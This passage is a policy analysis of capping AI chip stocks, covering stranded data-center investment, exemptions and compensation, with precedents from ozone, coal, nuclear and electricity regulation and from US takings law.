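A *cut-off date* exempts projects whose owners signed contracts before a certain day. Negotiators included such an exemption in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to satisfy the Soviet Union. The treaty capped each country's production based on its 1986 output. A country could add the output of factories that were under construction or contract before September 16, 1987, the day the treaty opened for signature, if its national legislation had included them before 1987. It also had to finish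 them by the end of 1990. The legislation requirement prevented governments from making up factory plans during the talks, and the 1990 deadline kept them from holding old permits for later use.

An exemption for AI chips could copy both dates. Companies could in theory backdate private contracts, but large leases and purchase commitments appear in public accounts every quarter. Chinese companies publish less, so American negotiators would probably insist on physical evidence for sites in China.

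A government could also let the market choose the sites by issuing *tradable allowances*, each permitting its holder to run one H100-equivalent, with the total equal to the cap. Suppose a million running chips are worth $60 billion to their owner. A company that has sunk 80 percent of the $45 billion cost needs $9 billion more to finish, so it would pay up to $51 billion for a million allowances. A company that has sunk 10 percent needs another $40.5 billion and would pay at most $19.5 billion. The nearly finished site therefore gets the allowances, and officials don't have to inspect anyone's accounts. With a cap of 10 million, trading could bring the loss down to the $108 billion calculated earlier.

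In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue for trading on other grounds. They say AI companies keep adding computing power because it is simpler than using it efficiently. This increases energy use and leaves academics and smaller companies behind. Trading would make waste expensive, but it wouldn't necessarily help small companies, because the largest cloud companies could outbid them. Governments would probably also have to ban sales of allowances between countries, or one country could buy a rival's share of the world's chips.

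### Rules that spare existing equipment

Many environmental laws apply only to new equipment. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required new power plants to meet strict federal standards but left most existing plants under looser state rules. Congress expected the old plants to close soon. But owners could avoid the cost of modern pollution controls by keeping old plants open, and many coal plants from before 1970 ran for decades. Stavins (2006), in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, argues that such rules slow the replacement of old equipment and can even cause more pollution than having no rule.

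Repairs became another problem. Under Congress's 1977 amendments, an old plant lost its exemption if its owner made a major change that increased pollution, but routine maintenance didn't count. In 1999 the federal government sued seven utilities for rebuilding old plants and describing the work as maintenance. Chip owners could do the same by "repairing" a server with a part that is several times faster. A rule that lets owners replace retired chips should therefore count H100-equivalents rather than chips. In 1990 Congress finally put the old plants under a national cap on sulfur pollution with tradable allowances, which most plants received free.

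Leniency toward old equipment is less harmful with chips than with coal plants. An old coal plant pollutes more than a new one, but an old chip provides less computing power, which is what the cap is meant to limit. Old chips do use more electricity per calculation, and they may also be harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues hope that chips with secure built-in monitoring will be available after two to five years of development. If a cap leads owners to keep their old chips for longer, inspectors will have to wait longer for these chips to replace them.

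The argument for restricting only new investment is mainly political. *Instrument choice and stranded assets in the transition to clean capital* (Rozenberg, Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte, 2020) compares a carbon price with rules that apply only to new equipment. In the paper's model, the carbon price achieves the climate target at the lowest total cost, but it immediately hurts the owners of polluting plants, who leave some plants idle. Rules on new investment cost society more, but they strand no assets and protect the income of the owners most likely to resist.

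This compromise should be cheaper for a chip cap than for a carbon limit because chips wear out quickly. After a ban on new chips, nearly all of today's chips would be gone in five or six years, compared with about 40 years for existing coal plants after a ban on new ones. But the model leaves out half-finished projects. In the example, a freeze on installations strands $171 billion, all of it in unopened sites, even though every existing chip keeps running. To strand nothing, the rule would have to exempt every project that companies have started paying for, and the chip stock would reach 22 million.

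### Limiting use instead of numbers

A use limit avoids most of these problems. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, all 22 million chips could go into service, and owners would mainly lose the income from banned training runs.

Inspectors would have to distinguish training new models from running existing ones. One method Scher describes is to divide a data center into groups of perhaps 64 chips and restrict communication between the groups. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data at every step, while chips that answer users' questions hardly need to communicate outside their own group. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the calculations to check that the owner reported them honestly. Scher says this research is at an early stage and that better methods of training across distant chips might defeat the communication limits.

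If these checks fail, a violator with 100,000 H100s at one site, running at half their maximum speed, could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the most that MIRI's draft allows, in less than six hours. Freezing the country's stock at 10 million chips would not prevent this, since that is a hundred times as many as the violator would need.

A stock cap does help against much larger runs. A run of 10<sup>29</sup> operations would take about 234 days on 10 million chips but 106 days on 22 million, so the lower cap would give other governments four more months to notice and respond. The run would actually take longer in both cases, because nobody could use all of a country's chips for one run.

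Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could violate the agreement faster if the chips still exist. They write that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if countries dismantled their chips and chip factories. They chose the more permissive agreement to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to offset that risk. Their choice also depends on timing, because once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, inspectors can no longer let owners run whatever models they already have. The use limit might then strand many chips by forcing them to stand idle.

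### Would a cap crash the market?

Anton Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that a ban on data-center construction "means a crash of the AI market". Leicht, who works on international AI policy, was writing about proposals to pause AI and the moratorium bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, but his point applies to any cap that stops companies from building. He thinks AI is developing under unusually good conditions, with several private companies in the lead and democracies in control of most of the supply chain. He fears that if investors lose their money once, the industry that replaces this one may be under worse control.

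The example supports his prediction of a crash even with generous exemptions. A cap of 16 million chips strands only $27 billion, but it cuts chip purchases in year 4 from 10 million to 2 million. Shareholders in chipmakers would expect this drop and sell on the day the cap was announced. Exemptions mainly protect the lenders and landlords of unfinished sites, which still matters because a fall in share prices does more damage when it also makes borrowers default. Ramzanali warns that a fall in the AI market could resemble the 2008 crisis more than the dot-com crash, partly because so much of the financing is hard to trace.

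Leicht argues that Congress would pass the wrong kind of pause. He writes that support for a pause comes from the left and right wings, and that ideas from that coalition seldom win the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate. If the coalition did win, its members would want a quick success before the next presidential campaign, so they would restrict American data centers and leave the treaty for later. Computing power would then move abroad, and a single country that refused to join could attract all of it.

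A cap in one country would indeed achieve little. If country A alone adopted the 12-million cap, companies could install many of the 10 million blocked chips in other countries. They would lose less money than under a worldwide cap, and the world would have almost as much computing power as with no cap. Developers might also move quickly. The Carnegie Endowment ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive places to build data centers, but a one-year delay would put the United States behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Leicht's objection is much weaker against a cap that takes effect only once China has also accepted it. He doubts that such a treaty can be reached soon, and if it required Senate approval, it would need two-thirds of the votes.

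Wenger argues nearly the opposite on Continuations. He accepts that a slowdown would probably make the stock market fall, but thinks "a managed correction now" is better than an unmanaged one later, after companies have borrowed far more. He also thinks every AI company would benefit from an agreement, because it would give revenue time to catch up. In his view, businesses need years to make use of the models they already have, and each lab keeps spending only because it would fall behind if it stopped alone.

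The cost-of-delay calculation supports Wenger on timing, since waiting a year adds $189 billion to the loss. But he assumes a crash will come anyway. If demand keeps up with supply, the cap would cause a correction that would not otherwise happen. His claim that every company gains is also too strong, since chipmakers and neoclouds with unfinished sites would lose heavily. Chip shares ended November 2026 more than a third below their June peak. A correction of the kind Wenger describes had therefore already begun without any agreement, but the unfinished sites and their debts remained.

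Scher and colleagues write that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies them. The stranded investment is trivial on their assumptions. US regulators value a life at roughly $13 million when they evaluate safety rules, which comes to more than $4,000 trillion for the whole American population. At that value, a freeze that strands $171 billion would be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.004 percentage points. The benefits that people would miss from more advanced AI are a much larger loss than the stranded investment. This argument won't persuade people who think the risk is negligible, because they won't accept even the $171 billion loss.

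Scher himself doubts that the comparison with past treaties makes the politics easy. He notes that the market for ozone-damaging chemicals was worth about $10 billion when governments restricted it, while Nvidia's shares were worth $4 trillion in August 2025. These figures measure different things, but Nvidia's data-center sales alone were running at more than $400 billion a year by October 2026, about forty times the size of the chemical market without adjusting for inflation.

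The AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, avoids most of the stranded investment by letting the stock of chips grow, but it might still cause a crash. One commenter on the project's announcement noted that the plan begins with a temporary full shutdown and that investors couldn't be sure it would end. The commenter guessed that the initial fall in share prices would be 30 to 50 percent as large as if governments dismantled the whole chip supply chain. Someone replied that the lower figure might be twice what it should be. Neither gave a calculation, but both expected the plan's announcement to hurt investors who would later be allowed to build.

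Forethought objects that Plan A only postpones the problem. By 2040 the world would have about 10,000 times as much computing power as in 2030, and if the agreement then failed, an intelligence explosion could be hundreds of times faster. Forethought leans toward first banning new computing power and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better software, though it concedes that software progress is harder to keep from leaking to secret projects. Governments could add chips later if that proved safe, but people would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones.

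In the example, if the government chose a cap of 12 million chips and regretted it, it could let companies build another 10 million and would have lost only time. If it allowed 22 million and then needed to return to 12 million after year 3, owners would have to shut down 10 million working chips. Even the oldest 10 million would have about half their lives left and be worth about $177 billion, not counting the empty buildings or the sites planned for year 4.

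## Compensating owners and meeting legal claims

In the worked example, a cap of 12 million H100-equivalents strands $99 billion of investment before salvage. A government could repay some of that money, but the half-built sites would still stand empty. Compensation moves the loss from the owners to taxpayers, or whoever else pays, without reducing it. Governments have usually paid because owners could otherwise have blocked the policy or because a court might have ordered payment anyway.

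### What a payment can buy

A freeze would cost the neocloud with the half-built site $3.7 billion, made up of a $1.7 billion loss and $2 billion in missed profit. If the government promised to repay the $1.7 billion, the neocloud would gain only $2 billion by defeating the freeze, so it would have less reason to try.

The government could also pay only those owners who gave up their right to sue. The neocloud would then choose between a guaranteed $1.7 billion and a lawsuit that might overturn the freeze. Ignoring legal fees, it should take the money unless it thinks it has more than a 46 percent chance of winning (1.7 divided by 3.7). Germany included such a clause in its contract with the coal company RWE. But the US Constitution protects lobbying, so an American government couldn't require owners to stop opposing the cap in Congress.

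Payments work best with owners who mainly want their money back, such as neoclouds, landlords and lenders. Nvidia would lose years of future sales, and few governments would pay for those. A defense ministry that wants more computing power has no financial loss to repay. No government could compensate shareholders for a loss like the $20 trillion fall in McCluskey's model, which is about 200 times the stranded investment in the example.

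### Three ways to set the sum

The simplest method is for the government to pay owners their *unrecovered cost*, which is what they have spent and not yet earned back, minus salvage value. If owners recover a fifth of what they have sunk, as assumed earlier, the government would pay 80 percent of $99 billion, or about $79 billion. Auditors can check the spending against invoices. But owners would receive just as much for a site that would have failed as for one that would have succeeded.

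A government could instead pay what the unfinished sites would have sold for just before it announced the cap, again minus salvage. A buyer would estimate a site's value when it opens and subtract the cost of finishing it. In the example, finishing sites costs another $27 billion per million year-2 chips and $40.5 billion per million year-3 chips. If finished sites are worth $50 billion per million chips, the unfinished sites are worth $92 billion for the 4 million blocked year-2 chips and $57 billion for the 6 million blocked year-3 chips. Subtracting $20 billion of salvage leaves $129 billion.

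| Value of finished sites, per million H100-equivalents | Payment at unrecovered cost | Payment at earlier market value |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $79 billion | $129 billion |
| $45 billion | $79 billion | $79 billion |
| $40 billion | $79 billion | $38 billion |

The two methods give the same answer when finished sites are worth exactly what they cost. If they are worth less, the market-value method leaves out the losses that owners would have suffered even without a cap. In the last row, the year-3 sites are not worth finishing, so their owners get nothing beyond salvage.

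The weakness of market value is that a small disagreement about what the finished sites are worth becomes a large one about the payment. Lowering their estimated value by 10 percent, from $50 billion to $45 billion, lowers the payment by almost 40 percent. Unfinished data centers are rarely sold, so each side would hire experts to defend its own estimate. The payment would also depend on the valuation date, since investors' opinions of AI companies changed greatly within weeks in late 2026.

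In a *reverse auction*, the government doesn't have to estimate anything. It announces how much capacity it wants to retire, owners bid the least they would accept, and the government takes the lowest bids. Suppose finished sites are worth $45 billion per million chips and the government wants owners to give up 10 million planned chips. Honest owners would bid $3.6 billion per million for year-3 chips and $14.4 billion per million for year-2 chips. The government would buy out all 8 million year-3 chips and 2 million year-2 chips for about $58 billion. This is $21 billion less than the unrecovered cost in the table, because the auction picks the projects in which owners have invested the least.

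But owners have good reason to bid more than their true minimum. If every owner guessed the highest successful bid and asked for that, the government would pay $144 billion. A cap would also make chips scarcer, which might raise the value of those that owners keep to $60 billion per million chips, so even bids at owners' true minimums would total about $208 billion. The government can therefore afford an auction only if owners who refuse to sell can expect something worse later.

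### Germany's coal exit

Germany used this threat to close its hard-coal plants. Under a 2020 law, owners could bid in auctions for payment until 2026, and from 2027 the government could close the remaining plants without compensation. The maximum bid also fell, from €165,000 per megawatt in the first auction to €89,000 for plants closing in 2026. In the first auction, the Federal Network Agency accepted bids for about 4,800 megawatts for a total of about €317 million, an average of €66,000 per megawatt.

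One winner was the Moorburg plant, which had cost about €3 billion. At the maximum bid, its owner, Vattenfall, would have received €264 million for roughly 1,600 megawatts, less than a tenth of what the plant had cost. Vattenfall accepted because it no longer expected the plant to make money. An auction compensates owners for what they could still earn, so they may settle for a small part of what they spent.

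Germany negotiated with its lignite (brown coal) companies instead. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024) explains that each lignite plant depends on a neighboring mine, so the government had to plan their closures together. RWE and LEAG also controlled 90 percent of the capacity, so an auction would have had little real competition. An auction of American data-center projects could have the same problem, because half a dozen companies control much of the pipeline.

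RWE is to receive €2.6 billion from Germany for closing plants. The sum would have been much smaller if Germany had paid only for costs RWE had not yet recovered, because 14 of the company's 16 installations would have been fully written off by the time they closed, and the other two would have had a book value of about €570 million. Germany justified the larger sum by *forgone profits*, the money RWE would have earned by keeping the plants open.

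The European Commission, which has to approve such payments, questioned whether the plants would have run for another 48 to 70 years, as the first calculation assumed, and whether its discount rate of 7.5 percent allowed for enough risk. Then the energy crisis raised Germany's average wholesale electricity price from €30.50 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.40 in 2022. Germany recalculated and found that eight plants would have earned €2.2 billion by the end of 2026, more than the €1.7 billion that the future payments were worth at the time. It could therefore justify the same compensation with a few years of crisis profits instead of decades of uncertain ones.

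Germany will set part of LEAG's compensation later. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*, Germany first covers the company's fixed extra costs, including payments to workers and the cost of restoring mines. A formula will determine LEAG's forgone profits when each plant actually closes. According to World Energy, about €1.2 billion is for social and mining costs and €550 million for forgone profits.

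Paying compensation later would spare the government from guessing what a data center might have earned in 2029, but it couldn't copy Germany's formula directly. Germany estimated that closing RWE's plants would raise electricity prices by only about 3 percent by 2026. A chip cap could raise chip rents by far more, and a formula based on actual rents would pay owners as if their blocked chips had earned those higher rents. The government would have to use rents from before the cap was announced or from a country outside the cap.

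Compensation can end up in court. Competitors have complained that RWE's compensation gives it an unfair advantage, and the EU's General Court was due to hold a hearing on aid to RWE on December 2, 2026, according to *RWE Aktie* (2026). The article does not establish who sued. A small neocloud might similarly object if the government paid Microsoft for empty buildings.

### Germany's nuclear exit

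Germany's nuclear companies received partial compensation only after ten years of litigation. In 2002 the government limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce. In December 2010 a new government added about 12 years of production per reactor. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the same government canceled the extension and set closing dates.

The companies sued, and the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the closures were not an expropriation, because neither the state nor anyone else acquired the plants (*The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act*, press release, 2016). The court also held that the government could cancel the 12-year extension without paying for the lost production, which the companies had received as a political gift. But the government had to provide a remedy for two companies that could no longer use up their 2002 allowances, which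 had been part of the original bargain for closing the reactors. It also had to provide one for some companies that had invested in their plants between December 8, 2010, and March 16, 2011, relying on the government's decision to extend the plants' lives.

E.ON said it had invested several hundred million euros because of the extension, according to FluxEnergie's *E.ON welcomes ruling by Federal Constitutional Court*. The environment minister took the ruling as a victory and said that "demands for billions are now off the table", Seed Daily reported. She was too optimistic, because although Parliament passed a remedy in 2018, the court found in 2020 that it had never taken effect, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's release *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020).

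Sweden's state-owned Vattenfall was meanwhile seeking about €4.7 billion in a separate claim before an international tribunal in Washington. In March 2021 Germany agreed to pay four companies a total of about €2.4 billion to end all the cases. Vattenfall received €1.4 billion and RWE €880 million, mostly for electricity they could no longer produce, at about €33 per megawatt-hour.

A government that promotes data centers and then blocks them would face the same complaint Germany faced after reversing its 2010 extension of nuclear plant lifetimes. President Trump's support for the launch of Stargate would help an owner who claimed to have relied on official encouragement, though American courts would not apply German law.

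### Why Dutch courts refused compensation

In December 2019 the Netherlands banned coal in power plants but let the newest ones burn it until 2030. Uniper had opened a €1.6 billion plant near Rotterdam only a few years earlier. Uniper and RWE sued for compensation. *Dutch court dismisses damage claims by RWE and Uniper*, published by SOMO, which campaigns against such claims, lists the amounts sought as €1.4 billion for RWE and €1 billion for Uniper. However, BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that Uniper never disclosed its figure.

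A district court rejected the claims in 2022. GAVC Law's *Dutch court denies RWE Uniper damages for coal phase out* (2022) sets out the test the court applied, which comes from European human rights law:

1. Does the company have property?
2. Has the state interfered with it?
3. Did the interference have a basis in law?
4. Did it serve the public interest?
5. Did it strike a fair balance, or did it place an excessive burden on one owner?

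Only the last step was seriously disputed. The Hague appeals court, Gerechtshof Den Haag (2025), upheld the ruling against Uniper in June 2025. It assumed in Uniper's favor that the plant would have to close and that this would be a very serious loss. But Uniper would keep its valuable port site, which it held on a 79-year lease. More importantly, the government had warned for years before Uniper's final decision in April 2009 that new coal plants would have to cut their emissions drastically. Investors had been told in an official report in 2005 that a plant built then would last until about 2050, when it could no longer emit any carbon dioxide. The court concluded that Uniper had taken a normal business risk.

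The government also argued that coal would be unprofitable by 2030 anyway. The court rejected this argument for lack of evidence, because coal and carbon prices had fallen since the government made its calculation. A government that tries to reduce its chip payments by the losses owners would have suffered without a cap should expect the same difficulty.

Ten years' notice helped the Dutch government as well. It closed a different plant, Vattenfall's Hemweg, at the end of 2019 with hardly any notice, and paid €52.5 million. A chip cap would probably come with short notice and few earlier warnings, so it would be more like the Hemweg closure. Governments could improve their position by warning publicly now that they may limit chips.

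### American customers pay for unused power plants

When American states opened electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, customers could buy cheaper power elsewhere. Utilities argued that they had built expensive plants because regulators had told them to serve everyone. Moody's estimated in 1995 that competition could cost utilities about $135 billion.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity, decided in 1996 that utilities could charge departing wholesale customers for "legitimate, prudent and verifiable" costs. It calculated the charge as

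(revenue the utility expected from the customer − market value of the power released) × years it could reasonably have expected to keep the customer

A customer paying $10 million a year owed $15 million for leaving if the utility could resell the power for $7 million a year and could have expected to keep the customer for five more years. For contracts signed after July 11, 1994, the utility could recover nothing unless the contract provided for it.

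States made similar arrangements for households and businesses. California froze electricity rates and let utilities use the difference between those rates and the lower wholesale price to pay off old plants. The state's utilities also sold about $6 billion of bonds, which customers repaid through a separate charge. But in 2000 wholesale prices rose far above the frozen rates, and the utilities had to sell electricity for less than they paid for it. Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy in April 2001.

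Critics objected that customers were paying for the utilities' bad investments and that shareholders had already earned returns for taking risks. The utilities' reply was fairly strong, because regulators had approved their plants and limited their profits. Neoclouds can't make the same argument, since nobody required them to build or capped what they could earn.

### Takings claims in the United States

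The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". The government almost always has to pay for property it physically seizes. The Supreme Court applied this rule to raisins in 2015, and the same rule would cover seized chips. A ban on installing chips leaves them with the owner, so courts would normally use the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which is more lenient toward the government.

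In that case, New York refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The Supreme Court considered three factors and ruled for the city:

- **Economic impact.** The owner could still run the station profitably and transfer some building rights to nearby sites. A neocloud that recovers only a fifth of its money would have a better case, but tradable allowances or a sale of the building would weaken it.
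- **Investment-backed expectations.** Courts ask whether the owner could reasonably have expected to use the property as planned. Owners could point to years of official encouragement. The government could reply that it has restricted exports of AI chips since 2022, though those rules left domestic data centers alone.
- **Character of the government's action.** A general rule that protects the public counts in the government's favor, and an action that singles out one owner or resembles a seizure counts against it.

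Owners seldom win under this test, and other cases would also help the government. In 1942 the government closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for the war, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the mine owners were owed nothing. In 2002 the Court ruled that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, which suggests that a short freeze on chips would not automatically be one either. A company whose chip order became worthless would have an even weaker claim. When the government requisitioned a steelmaker's output during the First World War, the Court refused to compensate a customer who had contracted to buy the steel.

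Even a successful takings claim usually wins the owner only money, generally the property's market value, and not the right to install the chips. To overturn the cap, owners would have to argue that the president or an agency lacked the authority to impose it. Congress could therefore reduce the risk of the cap being overturned by writing both the cap and the compensation into law.

### Treaty claims and contract suits

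Many investment treaties let a foreign investor sue a government before a private tribunal. *Investor-state disputes threaten the global green transition* (Tienhaara et al., 2022) estimates that oil and gas investors could claim $340 billion if governments canceled projects to meet climate goals, more than the world's public spending on climate finance in 2020. This is an upper bound, because not every investor would sue and many would lose.

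These claims can greatly exceed what an investor has spent, because tribunals sometimes award future profits. In 2019 a tribunal ordered Pakistan to pay the would-be developers of a copper mine about $4.1 billion, plus interest, although they had invested only about $220 million. The owner of an announced data center could likewise, in principle, claim more than it had spent on the project.

The United States and China have no investment treaty with each other, and American companies can't use a treaty against their own government. Third countries that join the cap face a greater risk of treaty claims. Malaysia, for example, belongs to a Pacific trade agreement that lets investors from several other members bring claims against it. Companies may also move to get treaty protection. Shell was able to sue the Dutch government over the closure of the Groningen gas field because it had moved its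 headquarters from the Netherlands to Britain, according to The Ecologist's *Shell shock for Dutch climate policy*.

A country that leaves a treaty can still face claims under it for years. Both countries left the Energy Charter Treaty, on which Shell relies, in 2025, but existing investments stay protected for 20 years. EU governments have a stronger defense against claims by EU companies. Germany's highest civil court ruled in July 2023 that the treaty provides no valid basis for arbitration between an EU company and an EU state, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Minister voor Klimaat en Energie* (2023). By then Uniper had dropped its treaty case against the Netherlands at the request of the German government, which had rescued its parent company. The cases still cost Dutch taxpayers €5.4 million, according to SOMO's *RWE’s arbitration case against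 Dutch state over coal ban inadmissible* (2023). Countries that agree on a chip cap could prevent such cases by agreeing at the same time to bar their investors from bringing treaty claims over it.

Companies would also sue one another over rent, delivery and guarantees, and a government payment could change who wins. In the El Paso example, Meta owes $7 billion if its guarantee applies. If the government paid that $7 billion to the venture that owns the buildings, Meta would have no shortfall to cover, so the payment would benefit Meta even if Congress had meant it for lenders. The government should find out who bears the loss under the contracts, pay for each building or chip only once, and require the recipient to give up any overlapping claim.

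### How a promise to pay encourages building

Compensation makes companies willing to build even when a cap is more likely. The data center in the earlier example, which gains $2 billion without a cap and loses $4 billion with one, is worth building without compensation only if the chance of a cap is below one-third. If the government will repay half the loss, the company builds at any chance below one-half. If the government will repay all of it, the company builds even when a cap is almost certain, because it can't lose money.

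If the chance of a cap is 50 percent, the fully insured company's expected gain from the project is $1 billion, while taxpayers' expected loss is $2 billion. The economists Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro described this problem in *The Taking of Land* in 1984. Sen and von Schickfus found from share prices that investors in German utilities expected compensation, which suggests that the problem also arises in practice.

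The government can limit what it owes by setting a *compensation cut-off date* and repaying only what owners had spent, or could no longer avoid spending, by that date. Suppose that in the worked example it sets the cut-off at today's date and then takes a year to agree on the 12-million cap. If companies keep building during that year, the loss before salvage rises from $99 billion to $288 billion. With 20 percent salvage, repaying all unrecovered costs would take $230 billion, but with the cut-off the government would owe no more than $79 billion. Companies that knew about the cut-off would also build less.

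FERC's 1994 date and the German court's window for nuclear investments both worked this way. The German window closed on March 16, 2011, when the environment ministry announced a moratorium, more than four months before the new law. A government could likewise set the date by public notice before it has negotiated a cap, as long as the notice is clear enough that later investors can't claim surprise.

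Even if no cap followed, the notice would lead lenders to charge more for loans that might not be repaid, and some useful data centers might not get built. Companies also may not believe the notice. If a low cap would bankrupt several large borrowers at once, they may expect the government to rescue them whatever date it has announced. Compensating lenders for only part of their losses, even on loans made before that date, would give them a reason to lend carefully.

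### Should the public pay?

One argument against compensation is that owners knew the risk. Data-center investors chose a fast-changing industry, and CoreWeave's lenders charged more than 9 percent interest partly because they might not be repaid. But a high interest rate mostly reflects the risk that a company fails, and until recently few lenders could have taken an international chip cap seriously. The argument will be stronger once governments start negotiating a cap, and it is already stronger for sites begun in late 2026 than for those begun in 2023.

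A related argument is that compensation would use public money to rescue investors from a bad bet. The Dutch government made this argument about coal plants it said were already losing money. The argument is strong against payments based on unrecovered cost, since an owner whose site was going to fail would welcome a cap. Payments based on the earlier market value largely avoid the problem because they are low when investors already expect a project to fail. If the industry has overbuilt, compensation on this basis would be cheap.

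The public may also object to giving money to some of the world's richest companies while construction workers and towns get nothing. Germany's agreement with LEAG is a partial model, because much of the money goes to helping workers through the transition and restoring mines. A chip agreement could set aside money for laid-off workers and utility customers, and deny compensation to companies whose installed chips gain more value from the cap than their unfinished sites lose.

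The case for compensating owners is stronger if the payment leads to an earlier cap, because a year's delay would increase the loss by more than twice the $79 billion payment. But the government would have to believe that paying would end the resistance, and the companies most able to delay a cap may be the least interested in recovering their costs.

The government could raise the money from chip owners rather than taxpayers, because under a cap the owners of the 12 million permitted H100-equivalents would collect the scarcity rent. Raising $79 billion over five years would take about $1,320 a year for each H100-equivalent, or 15 cents an hour, ignoring interest. In the earlier example, a cap raised the rent on a $2-an-hour chip by $1.56 if demand was inelastic and by about 31 cents if it was elastic, so owners would still gain after paying the charge. They would find it hard to pass the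 charge on to customers, because the cap fixes the supply of chips and rents would already be as high as customers will pay. But the charge would fall most heavily on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it would reduce the gain that makes them the companies most likely to accept a cap.
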